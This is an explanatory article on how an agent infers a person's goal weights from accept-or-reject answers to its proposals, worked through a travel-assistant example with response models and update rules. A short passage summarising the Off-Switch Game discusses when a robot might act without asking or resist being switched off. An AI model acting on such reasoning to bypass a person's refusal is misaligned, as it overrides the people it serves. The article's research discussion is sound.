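# Learning what a person values from accept-or-reject answers to an agent's proposals

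## What an agent can learn from a yes or a no

An artificial agent (a program or robot that acts on someone's behalf) can learn what that person values from accept-or-reject feedback. The agent proposes a plan, the person accepts or rejects it, and the agent revises its estimate of the person's priorities before proposing another. This is difficult because the person's goals can conflict. For example, a traveller wants to arrive sooner and spend less, but the faster train costs more. The agent can look up the differences in time and price, but not how many euros an hour is worth to this traveller.

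*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025), a paper on programs that explain a puzzle's solution one step at a time, reports that weights like this one are hard to set by hand and differ from user to user. Most travellers can say whether they want the 9:40 instead, even though few could say what share of their satisfaction with a trip comes from its length.

### Proposals, baselines and weights

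Suppose the traveller already holds a booking, and an assistant suggests changes to it. Each suggestion is a *proposal*, meaning a plan, edit or offer that the person accepts or rejects. The *baseline* is what happens if the person rejects the proposal. Here, the traveller keeps the booking unchanged. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) uses the same setup for AI assistants that suggest edits and designs. An accepted edit becomes the new state of the work, and a rejected one leaves the work as it was.

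A proposal's *features*, written x, are the amounts by which it changes each goal compared with the baseline. The traveller has two goals, so there are two features: hours saved, and money saved in tens of euros. A train that arrives two hours earlier and costs ten euros more has the features (+2, −1). The *goal weights*, written w, are numbers that say how much each goal counts for the person. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the *gain*, the value of the proposal to this person over and above the baseline:

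gain = w × (hours saved) + (1 − w) × (tens of euros saved)

One number, w, is enough for two goals because the weights sum to 1. Fixing the sum doesn't change which proposals are good, because doubling both weights would only double every gain. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used the same convention for four goals, whose weights robot scouts had to infer from a player's answers. The weights are easier to understand as prices. At w = 0.5, an hour counts as much as €10. At w = 0.2, the traveller would pay at most €2.50 to save an hour, and at w = 0.8, at most €40.

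The weighted sum is a fairly strong assumption. It makes the fifth hour saved worth as much as the first, and it cannot represent a traveller who will pay for speed on the way out but not on the way home. It is simple, though, because the gain from a change does not depend on the trip it starts from. When the traveller accepts a proposal and the altered trip becomes the new baseline, the agent can keep using the same numbers.

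Before the first answer, the agent gives each possible value of w a probability. Statisticians call these probabilities the *prior*, and they call the probabilities revised after one or more answers the *posterior*.

### Three places where the problem arose

Economists have worked with yes-or-no answers since 1979, when Bishop and Heberlein introduced survey questions that name a single cost and ask for a yes or a no. Each answer tells the researcher only whether the respondent's value lies above or below that cost, as Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) write in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*. Online sellers who post prices likewise learn only whether a buyer's value is above or below the price. Kleinberg and Leighton began the study of this problem in 2003, and *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam, 2026) models a buyer's value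 as a weighted sum whose weights the seller never sees. The newest case is the AI assistant that suggests edits or plans. Zhu and colleagues point out that every suggestion is both an attempt to improve the work and a way to learn about the user.

These settings differ in who answers. A survey typically pools answers from hundreds of people, and a shop offers each price to a new buyer. An assistant asks the same person repeatedly to learn that person's weights.

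### How the answers compare with other feedback

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, in which the person tends to pick whatever serves their goals best. The kinds differ in which options the set contains, which makes them easy to compare.

In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the set of options contains everything they could have done instead. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that crosses a small grid with a rug on it. Suppose the robot shows a person two paths to the goal, one over the rug and one around it. If the person picks the path around the rug, the robot learns to keep off the rug but learns nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. The robot would also learn about the goal if the person demonstrated a whole path, because they could have stopped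 somewhere else.

Demonstrations are harder to collect, though. According to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting several kinds of feedback, they generally need an interface built for the particular task, and in some tasks with continuous controls people may be unable to give them at all. Yuan and colleagues add that in military and health-care work such data can be expensive or impossible to get. A demonstration also doesn't always carry more information than a choice between two options. In a toy environment in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the choice reduces the agent's uncertainty more if the person is erratic, while the demonstration reduces it more if the person is reliable, and the switch is abrupt. Presumably an erratic person has more ways to go wrong in a demonstration because there are more options. In the environments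 that Jeon and colleagues tested, it was best to ask for demonstrations at the start, when the agent knew little, and for comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

A rating is a score for one plan, say from 1 to 10. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also counts two-valued scores as ratings, which would make accept-or-reject the coarsest kind. The agent can learn more from a finer scale. If the traveller gives one train a 6 and another a 9, the agent learns that the second is much better, but if the traveller merely accepts both, it can't see the difference. However, a finer scale requires the traveller to decide what a 6 means. Comparisons are popular partly because of the assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) counts them among the most common types of feedback.

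In a comparison, the person sees two plans and picks one. Jeon and colleagues explain that if values are weighted sums, each pick divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary, and the agent can discard everything on one side. An answer to a proposal works the same way, with the baseline as the other plan. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines comparative feedback as information about how an agent's performance compares with a reference, and a baseline is a reference. A yes or no can therefore be classified as either a crude rating or a comparison in which one option is fixed.

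A yes or no is better read as a comparison with a baseline than as an absolute judgement of the proposal. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations, rather than by an absolute standard. The person may therefore be comparing the proposal with what they expected instead of with the official baseline. A traveller who expected the assistant to save three hours may turn down a saving of two, even though that is better than the existing booking.

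### Cheap answers that carry little

Accept-or-reject answers are attractive mainly because they come out of ordinary work. The traveller has to decide about the train anyway, and the agent needs only to note the decision. In code editors the volume can be enormous. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a system that handles over 400 million requests a day and whose suggestions are accepted with one key. The person still has to judge each proposal, which can take considerable effort. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a sweeping rewrite of code that may be an improvement but take too long to inspect.

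A yes or a no gives the agent at most one bit of information, the amount in the outcome of a fair coin toss. It gives less when the agent could have guessed the answer. A ten-point rating gives up to 3.3 bits, and a choice among a hundred itineraries up to 6.6. Noisy answers give much less than these maximums.

Economists have long found that each such answer reveals little. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* describes single yes-or-no questions as inefficient, because researchers need a very large number of them to estimate the spread of values in a population. Whitehead and colleagues give an idealized example with ten costs from $5 to $50 and 100 answers at each cost, in which the share of people who say yes falls steadily from 91% to 2%. Six methods of estimation applied to those thousand answers put the typical value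 between $18 and $21. The 120 real data sets that they collected are smaller and less orderly. They average 433 respondents each, and in 22% of the comparisons between two costs, a larger share of people said yes to the higher cost.

A survey that asks each respondent a follow-up question is closer to what an assistant does. The follow-up study found that the values implied by a person's first and second answers are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can badly distort the estimate. An agent that questions one person twenty times usually assumes that the same weights lie behind all twenty answers, which may be too strong an assumption.

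Another limit is that the agent learns only about differences that its own proposals contain, however many answers it gets. In the grid with the rug, both paths ended at the goal, so the choice between them taught the robot nothing about the goal. A travel assistant that never offers a trip with fewer changes of train will never find out that its user hates changing trains. In a demonstration, the person can reveal such a preference without the agent having to think of it first.

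### A travel assistant with four proposals

In a small example, the assistant considers three possible travellers: one with w = 0.2, who cares mostly about money; one with w = 0.5; and one with w = 0.8, who cares mostly about time. A real w could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but using three values keeps the arithmetic short. The assistant has no reason to favour any of the three, so its prior gives each a probability of one third. It has four proposals to choose from.

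| Proposal | Hours saved | Tens of euros saved | Gain | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −1 | 3w − 1 | −0.4 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| B | −1 | +2 | 2 − 3w | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| C | +1 | −2 | 3w − 2 | −1.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| D | +1 | +1 | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

For proposal A the gain is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, and the other rows are calculated similarly. If the traveller never errs, they accept exactly those proposals whose gain is above zero. The assistant first offers A. If the traveller refuses, w must be 0.2. If the traveller accepts, w could be 0.5 or 0.8, because A's gain is positive at both values, although it is nearly three times as large at 0.8. The assistant then offers C, which the traveller would accept only if w is 0.8, so the second answer determines w.

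One answer could not always have been enough, because three equally likely possibilities amount to about 1.58 bits of uncertainty and a yes or a no provides at most one bit. C is B with every sign reversed, so a yes to B and a no to C from this flawless traveller mean the same thing, and an assistant that asks about both wastes a question. D is the most agreeable of the four proposals but the least useful for learning, because all three travellers like it equally and no number of answers to it would change the assistant's estimate.

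Real travellers make mistakes, and some want more than a bare improvement before they bother to change a booking. To learn from them the assistant has to take several steps:

1. Work out the features of the proposal against the baseline, and from these its gain under each possible w.
2. Settle on a response model, a rule that gives the probability of acceptance for each w. The flawless traveller above is the simplest such rule, and nobody fits it.
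3. Put the proposal to the person, and use the rule to turn the prior into a posterior once the answer arrives.
4. Check whether answers of this kind could ever fix the weights, or whether, as with D, two different people would go on answering alike for ever.
5. Choose the next proposal, or stop asking and act on the estimate.

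## Modelling how a person decides to accept or reject

Before an agent can learn from a yes or a no, its designer has to choose a response model. The flawless traveller follows the simplest one, accepting a change if w·x ≥ c and rejecting it otherwise. Here w·x is the gain from the change, and c is the *threshold*, the gain at which a change becomes worth making.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this rule with c = 0. A robot proposes an action to a person and waits. The person allows the action if its value to them is at least zero, the value assigned to switching the robot off. Economists interpret survey answers the same way. In Hanemann and Kanninen's *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data* (1996), a respondent says yes to a public programme if she would be at least as well off with the programme and its cost as without either.

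The threshold may well be above zero, though, because rebooking is a nuisance and judging a proposal takes effort. At c = 0.6, the traveller with w = 0.5 refuses both A and B, even though each has a gain of 0.5. This threshold is worth €12 to that traveller and €30 to the one with w = 0.8, who gives money less weight.

The exact rule assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Suppose the traveller with w = 0.8 misreads the price and refuses A. An agent that applies the rule with c = 0 concludes that w must be 0.2 and rules out the true value, so no later answer can correct the error.

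### A rule that allows for mistakes

The usual remedy is to make acceptance more likely as the gain rises, without ever making it certain:

P(accept) = σ(β(w·x − c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It is 0.5 at zero, 0.731 at 1 and 0.881 at 2, and σ(−z) is always 1 − σ(z). A person whose gain sits exactly at the threshold is therefore equally likely to accept or reject. The *sharpness* β sets how reliably the answer follows the gain. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the rule approaches the exact one. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same curve but let β stand for the noise, so in their paper zero means a flawless person.)

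With β = 2 and c = 0, the four proposals have these probabilities of acceptance:

| Proposal | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.310 | 0.731 | 0.943 |
| B | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.310 |
| C | 0.057 | 0.269 | 0.690 |
| D | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

The traveller who cares mostly about money now accepts A nearly a third of the time, so one acceptance no longer rules out w = 0.2. But an acceptance now helps to distinguish w = 0.5 from w = 0.8, which it could not do with a flawless traveller. The traveller with w = 0.8 gains more from A and so accepts it more often, which makes each acceptance slight evidence for the higher weight.

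The formula follows from a choice between two options whose values the person perceives with some error. Suppose accepting feels worth w·x + e₁ and rejecting feels worth c + e₀, where e₁ and e₀ are independent random errors. The person accepts if e₀ ≤ d + e₁, where d = w·x − c. Now assume that each error falls below any value e with probability exp(−exp(−βe)). Statisticians call this an extreme-value distribution, and it looks like a slightly lopsided bell curve. Take β = 1, and write t for exp(−e₁). For a given e₁, the chance that e₀ is small enough is exp(−t·e^(−d)). Averaging over all possible values of e₁ gives

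P(accept) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t·e^(−d)) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d)

Any other β rescales the errors and turns d into βd. Hanemann and Kanninen note that normally distributed errors give the probit curve instead. It has much the same shape, so the extreme-value assumption is useful mainly because it makes the integral easy. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still uses this construction, in which a person compares a noisy value of the robot's plan with a noisy value of the status quo.

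### What the errors stand for

Researchers agree more on the formula than on how to interpret it. Hanemann and Kanninen assume that the respondent fully knows her own preferences, and that the errors represent what the investigator cannot observe about her or the item offered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the errors as real mistakes that people occasionally make, mostly when little is at stake. Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for something good enough. They fix how far a person falls short of the best option on average, assume as little as possible beyond that, and derive the same exponential formula.

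A single answer is consistent with any of these accounts, but they predict different answers when the agent repeats the question. If the traveller refused A because it involves a change at a station they hate, they will refuse it again tomorrow, but if they misread the price, they will probably accept it. An agent that assumes a new, independent error each time would count five refusals with the same cause as five separate pieces of evidence.

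What the person's errors mean also affects whether the agent should ask at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by asking a person who makes no errors. If the person does make errors, a robot that is fairly sure what they want may do better to act without asking. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

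The travel assistant faces a milder version of this. If it made change A without asking, the average gain over the three equally likely travellers would be 0.5. If it asks and the traveller never errs, the average rises to 0.63, because the one traveller who would lose by A refuses. The average with asking falls to 0.52 at β = 2 and to 0.42 at β = 1, where asking is worse than not asking, leaving aside anything the agent learns for next time. But this calculation counts every surprising refusal as a mistake. If the traveller had a good reason that the features leave out, the refusal was right, and an assistant that stopped asking would override it. The same curve, with the same β, can therefore support either asking or not asking, depending on why the traveller refuses.

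Guessing β is also risky. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating how rational people are can badly damage what an agent learns. Fitting β to data for each kind of feedback helped, even when people's mistakes were systematic. Whether β and c can be estimated from accept-or-reject answers alone is a separate question.

Proposal D shows another weakness of the logistic rule. D is quicker and cheaper than the existing booking, yet the rule predicts that each traveller will reject it about one time in eight, which seems too often. The rule depends only on the total gain, so it treats D like a proposal that has the same total gain but involves a painful trade-off. Hanemann and Kanninen criticise survey models for a related problem. Nobody can pay more than their income, and nobody should refuse a free improvement, but most models in use at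 the time broke at least one of these limits. They suggest cutting off the error distribution at the limit or placing the excess probability there. A travel assistant could similarly set a higher probability of acceptance for proposals with no drawbacks.

### What a rejection leads to

Designers can easily get the baseline wrong. If a flawless traveller with c = 0 rejects A, the inference about w depends on what the traveller expected to happen next.

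| What the traveller expects after rejecting A | What the "no" implies | Values of w still possible |
|---|---|---|
| The old booking stands | w < 1/3 | 0.2 |
| The assistant makes change D instead | w < 2/3 | 0.2 or 0.5 |
| D follows with probability 0.8; otherwise the old booking stands | w < 0.6 | 0.2 or 0.5 |

In the top row, the traveller compares A's gain, 3w − 1, with zero. If D is the agent's second-best plan and takes effect after a refusal, the traveller compares 3w − 1 with D's gain of 1. Relative to D, A saves one more hour and costs €20 more, the same features as C. Under the logistic rule with β = 2, the traveller with w = 0.5 therefore accepts A with probability 0.269 instead of 0.731, although neither the traveller nor the train has changed. An agent that still used the old booking as its baseline would wrongly take a refusal as a sign that this traveller cares mostly about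 money.

In the bottom row, nobody has promised the traveller anything, but the traveller expects that a refusal will probably bring a better offer, as in haggling. The same can happen in some surveys, such as those using the format that Hanemann and Kanninen call double-bounded. A respondent who says no to one cost is then asked about a lower one, so anyone who expected this would have a reason to say no.

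The problem is most acute when a seller deals with the same buyer repeatedly. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (2025) includes a case in which accepting a high price fixes all later prices at 20, while refusing it lowers them to 10. Even a buyer who values the item above the current price may then refuse to buy. A seller who searches for the buyer's value by repeatedly halving the range is especially vulnerable, since a single false answer can push the offers below half of what the item is worth to the buyer, according to *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014). The seller can still learn the buyer's value if the buyer cares more about the present than the far future, and *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) shows that this assumption is necessary.

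A travel assistant is supposed to be on the traveller's side, so the traveller has less reason to mislead it. But a traveller who presses "reject" just to see what else is available affects the estimate of their values in the same way as one who misleads the assistant, without intending to deceive. The designer's best option is probably to have the assistant state what will happen after a rejection, follow through, and calculate the gain from accepting relative to that outcome.

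### Feedback as a choice between outcomes

*Reward-rational choice*, the framework of Jeon and colleagues, has the advantage that it forces the designer to write the baseline down. Besides listing the person's options, the designer has to map each one to an outcome, meaning something the robot would actually do. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × the value of its outcome). For a proposal the options are "accept" and "reject". If the proposal's outcome is worth a and the baseline is worth b, then

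P(accept) = e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb)) = σ(β(a − b))

This is the logistic rule with c = 0, since a − b is the gain. A nonzero threshold c is equivalent to adding c to the value of rejecting. The robot scouts of Yuan and colleagues make the same kind of comparison between including a proposal and leaving it out.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the framework is often hard to apply directly, because some kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, have a huge or even infinite set of options. Accept-or-reject feedback avoids this problem because it has only two options. Its difficulty is in the mapping, as Jeon and colleagues' treatment of "off" feedback illustrates.

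While a robot carries out a plan, a person can at any moment press a button to switch it off or do nothing. Doing nothing maps to the robot's full planned route, and pressing the button maps to the route up to that moment followed by standing still until time runs out. Both outcomes share the part already travelled, so only what comes after it affects the choice. For example, the robot may be about to cross two squares of rug and then reach its goal. If each square lowers the person's reward by 1 and the goal adds 1.5, stopping is better by 0.5, and at β = 2 the person presses the button with probability 0.731. If they press it, the robot's estimate shifts towards weights that make the goal's reward smaller than the penalty for crossing two squares of rug.

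Someone who stops a robot at the edge of a rug may well intend to restart it on a path around the rug. If so, they were choosing between crossing the rug and taking a detour that also reaches the goal, and pressing "off" implies nothing about how much they value the goal. A designer who maps "off" to standing still has assumed that the person would be content with a robot that never reaches the goal.

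The fixed baseline also limits how much a robot can learn from being stopped. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency stops with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons in simulated grids, assuming that every answer is correct. Stops left the widest range of possible weights, both after five answers and with an unlimited supply. A stop compares a route only with its own beginning, so it gives information only about what lies on that route. But in grids with lava, stops did better than comparisons when the simulated teacher picked its feedback at random. The lava mattered most, and the stops clustered just short of it, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

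*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* tested the framework on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving. Other kinds matched or surpassed comparisons, the usual choice. Noise did the least harm to descriptions of which features are good or bad. Combining all six kinds did as well as the best single kind for one simulated runner, but no better than the average for a simulated walker. All the feedback came from a program, and its ratings ran from 1 to 10, so the results give little evidence of how well a person's plain yes or no would have worked.

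Designers can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations with demonstrations on small grids, assuming the wrong options often did no harm, with a median loss of zero, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of what the person valued. Accept-or-reject feedback has only two options, but the same error can occur if the person didn't notice the proposal.

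### Silence recorded as rejection

In Jeon and colleagues' "off" feedback, a person who does nothing lets the robot continue, so inaction counts as acceptance. Designers of code editors tend to count inaction as rejection instead. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a set-up for training a code-completion model on its users' answers. The software records an acceptance if the user presses Tab when the editor shows a suggestion. It records a rejection if the user makes some other edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds.

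This rule assumes that the user saw the suggestion, finished judging it within ten seconds and found it worse than carrying on alone. But a user who didn't respond may have been reading a different part of the file, still working through a long suggestion when the time ran out, or away from the desk. If the user typed the suggested line by hand, the software would treat this as "some other edit" and count it as a rejection, though it is closer to approval. RLinf did not really test the rule, because the team lacked enough users and had another language model score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. The reported improvement, from 4.5 to 6.9, is on that scale.

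The size of the error is easy to work out for the travel assistant. Suppose the traveller notices only 60% of its messages, and the assistant counts silence as a no. The probability of a recorded acceptance is then

P(accept) = 0.6 × σ(β(w·x − c))

With β = 2 and c = 0 as before, the traveller accepts even D, which every traveller likes, only 53% of the time. An assistant that didn't account for unread messages could attribute this low rate to a high threshold instead. It would estimate c at about 0.94 and conclude that the traveller hardly ever wants to change a booking.

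The recorded rejections also become much weaker evidence about w. A traveller who has read proposal A is 12 times as likely to refuse it if w is 0.2 as if w is 0.8. When unread messages count as refusals, the ratio falls to about 1.9. An assistant that uses a ratio of 12 when 1.9 is correct will be far too confident in its estimate of w after a few days without replies.

Where the software can distinguish a dismissal from a timeout, it should record them separately. If the chance of noticing a message does not depend on the weights w, timeouts carry no information about w and the agent can drop them. But it may depend on them, since a traveller who ignores messages because they are always in a hurry would probably also pay to save an hour.

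## Updating the estimated weights after each answer

After the person answers, the agent can use its response model to revise its estimate of the weights in three ways. *Cutting* discards every weight that contradicts the answer. *Bayes' rule* keeps all the weights but makes some more probable and others less. A *gradient step* keeps a single best guess and moves it towards weights that fit the answer better.

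### Cutting away weights that contradict an answer

Under the exact rule, the person accepts if w·x ≥ c, so each answer is a hard constraint on w. If c = 0 and the traveller accepts A, then 3w − 1 ≥ 0, and the assistant discards every w below 1/3. A saves two hours for €10, so only someone who values an hour at €5 or more would accept it. If the traveller also accepts B, then 2 − 3w ≥ 0, and w is at most 2/3. B costs an hour and saves €20, so an hour is worth at most €20 to this traveller. A traveller who accepts A but rejects B has w above 2/3.

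With a third goal, such as fewer changes of train, the possible weights fill a triangle instead of a line, and each answer cuts the triangle along a straight line. With more goals, the boundary w·x = c is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and only the weights on one side of it remain possible. The remaining region gains corners with more answers, so some methods enclose it in an ellipsoid, which is easier to store.

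Cutting away the weights that each answer rules out is fast, because a well-chosen proposal can remove about half of the remaining weights whatever the answer. But this method is vulnerable to mistaken answers. Krishnamurthy, Lykouris and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Search in the Presence of Irrational Agents*, study sellers who learn only whether each customer buys. They warn that one mistaken answer can make the remaining region wrong, and that yes-or-no feedback makes it hard to recover. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, prove that when people compare robot movements, one false answer leaves the true weights permanently outside the region, because the region never grows.

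In the earlier example, the traveller with w = 0.8 refuses A by mistake, which leaves only weights below 1/3. If the traveller then correctly refuses B, w must be above 2/3, and no weight satisfies both conditions. The assistant can tell that something is wrong, but not which answer is mistaken. If it had offered D instead, the traveller would have accepted, the answers would have been consistent, and the assistant would have kept its false estimate.

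Krishnamurthy and colleagues address this by keeping any weights that contradict no more than a certain number of answers. Suppose the assistant allows for one mistake. After the refusals of A and B, weights below 1/3 contradict one answer, weights above 2/3 contradict one, and those in between contradict both, so the assistant discards only those in between. If the traveller then accepts C, which also requires a w of at least 2/3, the low weights contradict two answers and only the region with the true value is left. Allowing for mistakes requires extra questions. A traveller who makes no mistakes, accepts A and refuses B has already shown that w is above 2/3, but an assistant that allows for one mistake must still keep everything from 1/3 upwards.

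The protected weights can also form separate pieces, as they did here after two answers, and there may be no single question whose plane spares them all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a suitable plane exists once the agent has asked enough questions, a number that grows with the number of mistakes allowed and with the square of the number of features. Their full method doesn't require knowing in advance how many answers will be wrong.

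Xie and colleagues instead use answers in batches. The designer sets the largest share of answers in a batch that could be wrong, and the method keeps the candidate weights that agree with enough of the batch. On simulated walking and object-handling tasks, this did about as well as existing methods when every answer was right, and much better when many were wrong. Eliminating candidates works best when answers are rarely wrong and the designer can set a realistic limit on the number of mistakes.

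### Multiplying by the probability of the answer

Bayes' rule avoids a hard boundary by using the probabilities from the response model:

P(w | answer) = P(w) × P(answer | w) / P(answer)

The assistant starts with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three travellers, and uses β = 2 and c = 0. When the traveller accepts A, the assistant multiplies the three priors by the corresponding probabilities of acceptance, 0.310, 0.731 and 0.943, which gives 0.103, 0.244 and 0.314. These add up to 0.661, the probability the assistant gave to a yes before asking. Dividing each product by this sum gives the posterior.

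| Answers so far | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Yes to A | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| No to A | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yes to A, no to B | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Yes or no to D | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

For a second answer, the assistant uses the posterior from the first answer as its prior. The order of the answers does not affect the final posterior, because updating only multiplies the probabilities together.

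Accepting A multiplies the odds of w = 0.8 over w = 0.2 by about 3, since 0.943 / 0.310 ≈ 3. Refusing it divides them by about 12, since 0.690 / 0.057 ≈ 12. A refusal is stronger evidence because a traveller who cares mostly about time hardly ever refuses A, while one who cares mostly about money sometimes accepts it.

The less likely answer must move the estimate further, because the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out. If the assistant could predict which way its estimate would move on average, it should already have moved it. In this example, before asking, the assistant expects a yes with probability 0.66 and a no with probability 0.34. A yes would lower the probability of w = 0.2 by 0.18, and a no would raise it by 0.35. The larger effect of an unexpected answer is an advantage only if the response model is right. If a refusal may come from an unread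 message, the answers with the largest effect are also among the least trustworthy.

The answer to D doesn't change the estimate. All three travellers accept D with probability 0.881, so the assistant multiplies every prior by the same number and then divides it out. Most proposals have more effect than this, but some have very little. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses the same rule to work out which of several types a website's visitor belongs to. In its example, two types are equally common. The first likes a certain category of content with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.1, so a single "like" raises the first type's probability from 0.5 to about 0.90. For another category the probabilities are 0.79 and 0.81, and a "like" only changes it from 0.5 to about 0.49.

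With Bayes' rule, later answers can also make up for a mistaken one. The traveller with w = 0.8 misread the price and refused A, which lowered the probability of w = 0.8 to 0.06. After the traveller correctly refused B and accepted C, that probability rose to 0.56, higher than that of any other value. The rule suits an assistant that asks one person a moderate number of questions and needs to know how sure it is of its estimate.

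### When the assumed sharpness is wrong

The recovery depends on β being about right. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, ask users to compare pairs of chatbot replies, with weights that sum to 1 as in the travel example. They prove that with an ordinary logistic curve, the most probable weights may not approach the true ones, even after unlimited random questions. The estimate can drift towards giving one goal all the weight.

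The reason is easiest to see when β is much too low, because the logarithm of the curve is then almost a straight line over the range of possible gains. The sum of straight lines is another straight line, whose highest point is always at one end. A traveller who answers consistently but only slightly prefers speed could therefore look like one who cares about nothing else.

Oh and colleagues replace the curve with a step that never quite reaches zero or one. With a floor of 0.1, each answer multiplies the probability of every weight that agrees with it by 0.9 and the probability of the rest by 0.1. After rescaling, a yes to A gives 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, and a no gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. This works like cutting, except that no weight's probability ever falls to zero, and the designer no longer has to guess β. But a yes to A no longer separates w = 0.5 from w = 0.8, because the rule ignores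 how large the gain is. It treats a person as equally likely to err over €1 and over €100, which is hard to believe. The logistic curve models mistakes more realistically, but it can mislead if its sharpness is wrong.

### Moving a single estimate

A gradient step is cheaper than either method because the agent stores only its current best guess. Let y be 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and let p = σ(β(w·x − c)) be the predicted probability of acceptance. The log-likelihood of the answer, which measures how well a given w explains it, is

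ℓ(w) = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The agent needs the slope of ℓ with respect to w. With two goals the gain is w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂, so it rises by x₁ − x₂ for each unit of w. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). The chain rule then gives

dℓ/dw = [y/p − (1 − y)/(1 − p)] × p(1 − p) × β(x₁ − x₂) = β(y − p)(x₁ − x₂)

The agent multiplies this by a step size and adds the result to w. The factor y − p is the prediction error, so a surprising answer moves the estimate further, as in Bayes' rule. The factor x₁ − x₂ measures how much the proposal's value depends on the balance between the two goals. It is 3 for A, −3 for B and 0 for D, so the answer to D again has no effect.

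At w = 0.5, the predicted probability for A is 0.731. With a step size of 0.1, a yes moves w up by 0.1 × 2 × 0.269 × 3 ≈ 0.16, to about 0.66. A no moves it down by 0.1 × 2 × 0.731 × 3 ≈ 0.44, to about 0.06. The decrease after a no is 2.7 times as large as the increase after a yes.

The Elo system updates chess ratings in the same way. A player's rating changes by a step size times the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) identifies this update as a form of gradient descent, and *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) derives it from the log-likelihood of a match result. With accept-or-reject answers, the match is between the proposal and the baseline, and the agent adjusts the weights of the goals instead of players' ratings.

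A step can take the estimate outside its allowed range. If the traveller refuses A a second time, the next step takes w from 0.06 to about −0.04, which would mean that the traveller prefers longer journeys. The assistant then sets w to the nearest allowed value, zero.

With many goals, the agent adds step size × β(y − p)x to the whole list of weights. The weights may then no longer sum to 1, so the agent *projects* them to the nearest list that does and has no negative entries. It subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets any negative result to zero, choosing the amount so that the total is 1. For example, if a step leaves three weights at 0.70, 0.45 and −0.05, subtracting 0.075 and setting the last weight to zero gives 0.625, 0.375 and 0. Step sizes are not comparable between the two versions. In the travel example, the full version needs a step size of 0.2 to match the one-number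 version at 0.1.

### What a point estimate leaves out

A single number for w does not show how sure the agent is. A w of 0.5 may be a guess before the first question or the result of a hundred answers, and a fixed step size moves it equally far in both cases. The gradient step moves w to 0.66 after a yes to A and to 0.06 after a no, overshooting the Bayesian posterior means of 0.60 and 0.31. A smaller step size would fix this but would slow the agent's early learning.

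The order of the answers also begins to affect the final estimate. If the traveller refuses A and then B, the steps move w from 0.5 to 0.06 and then to 0.65. If the traveller refuses B and then A, w ends at 0.35. Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order, with the most probability on w = 0.5.

Gradient steps are useful when there are many goals, many answers and little time for each update. They also cope fairly well with mistaken answers. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compare the guaranteed bounds on total error for a gradient method and their cutting method. The gradient method's bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, plus the number of irrational answers. The cutting method's bound grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of questions, but each irrational answer can add an amount proportional to the cube of the number of features. If nearly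 all the answers are sound, the cutting method needs fewer answers.

### Estimating many weights at once

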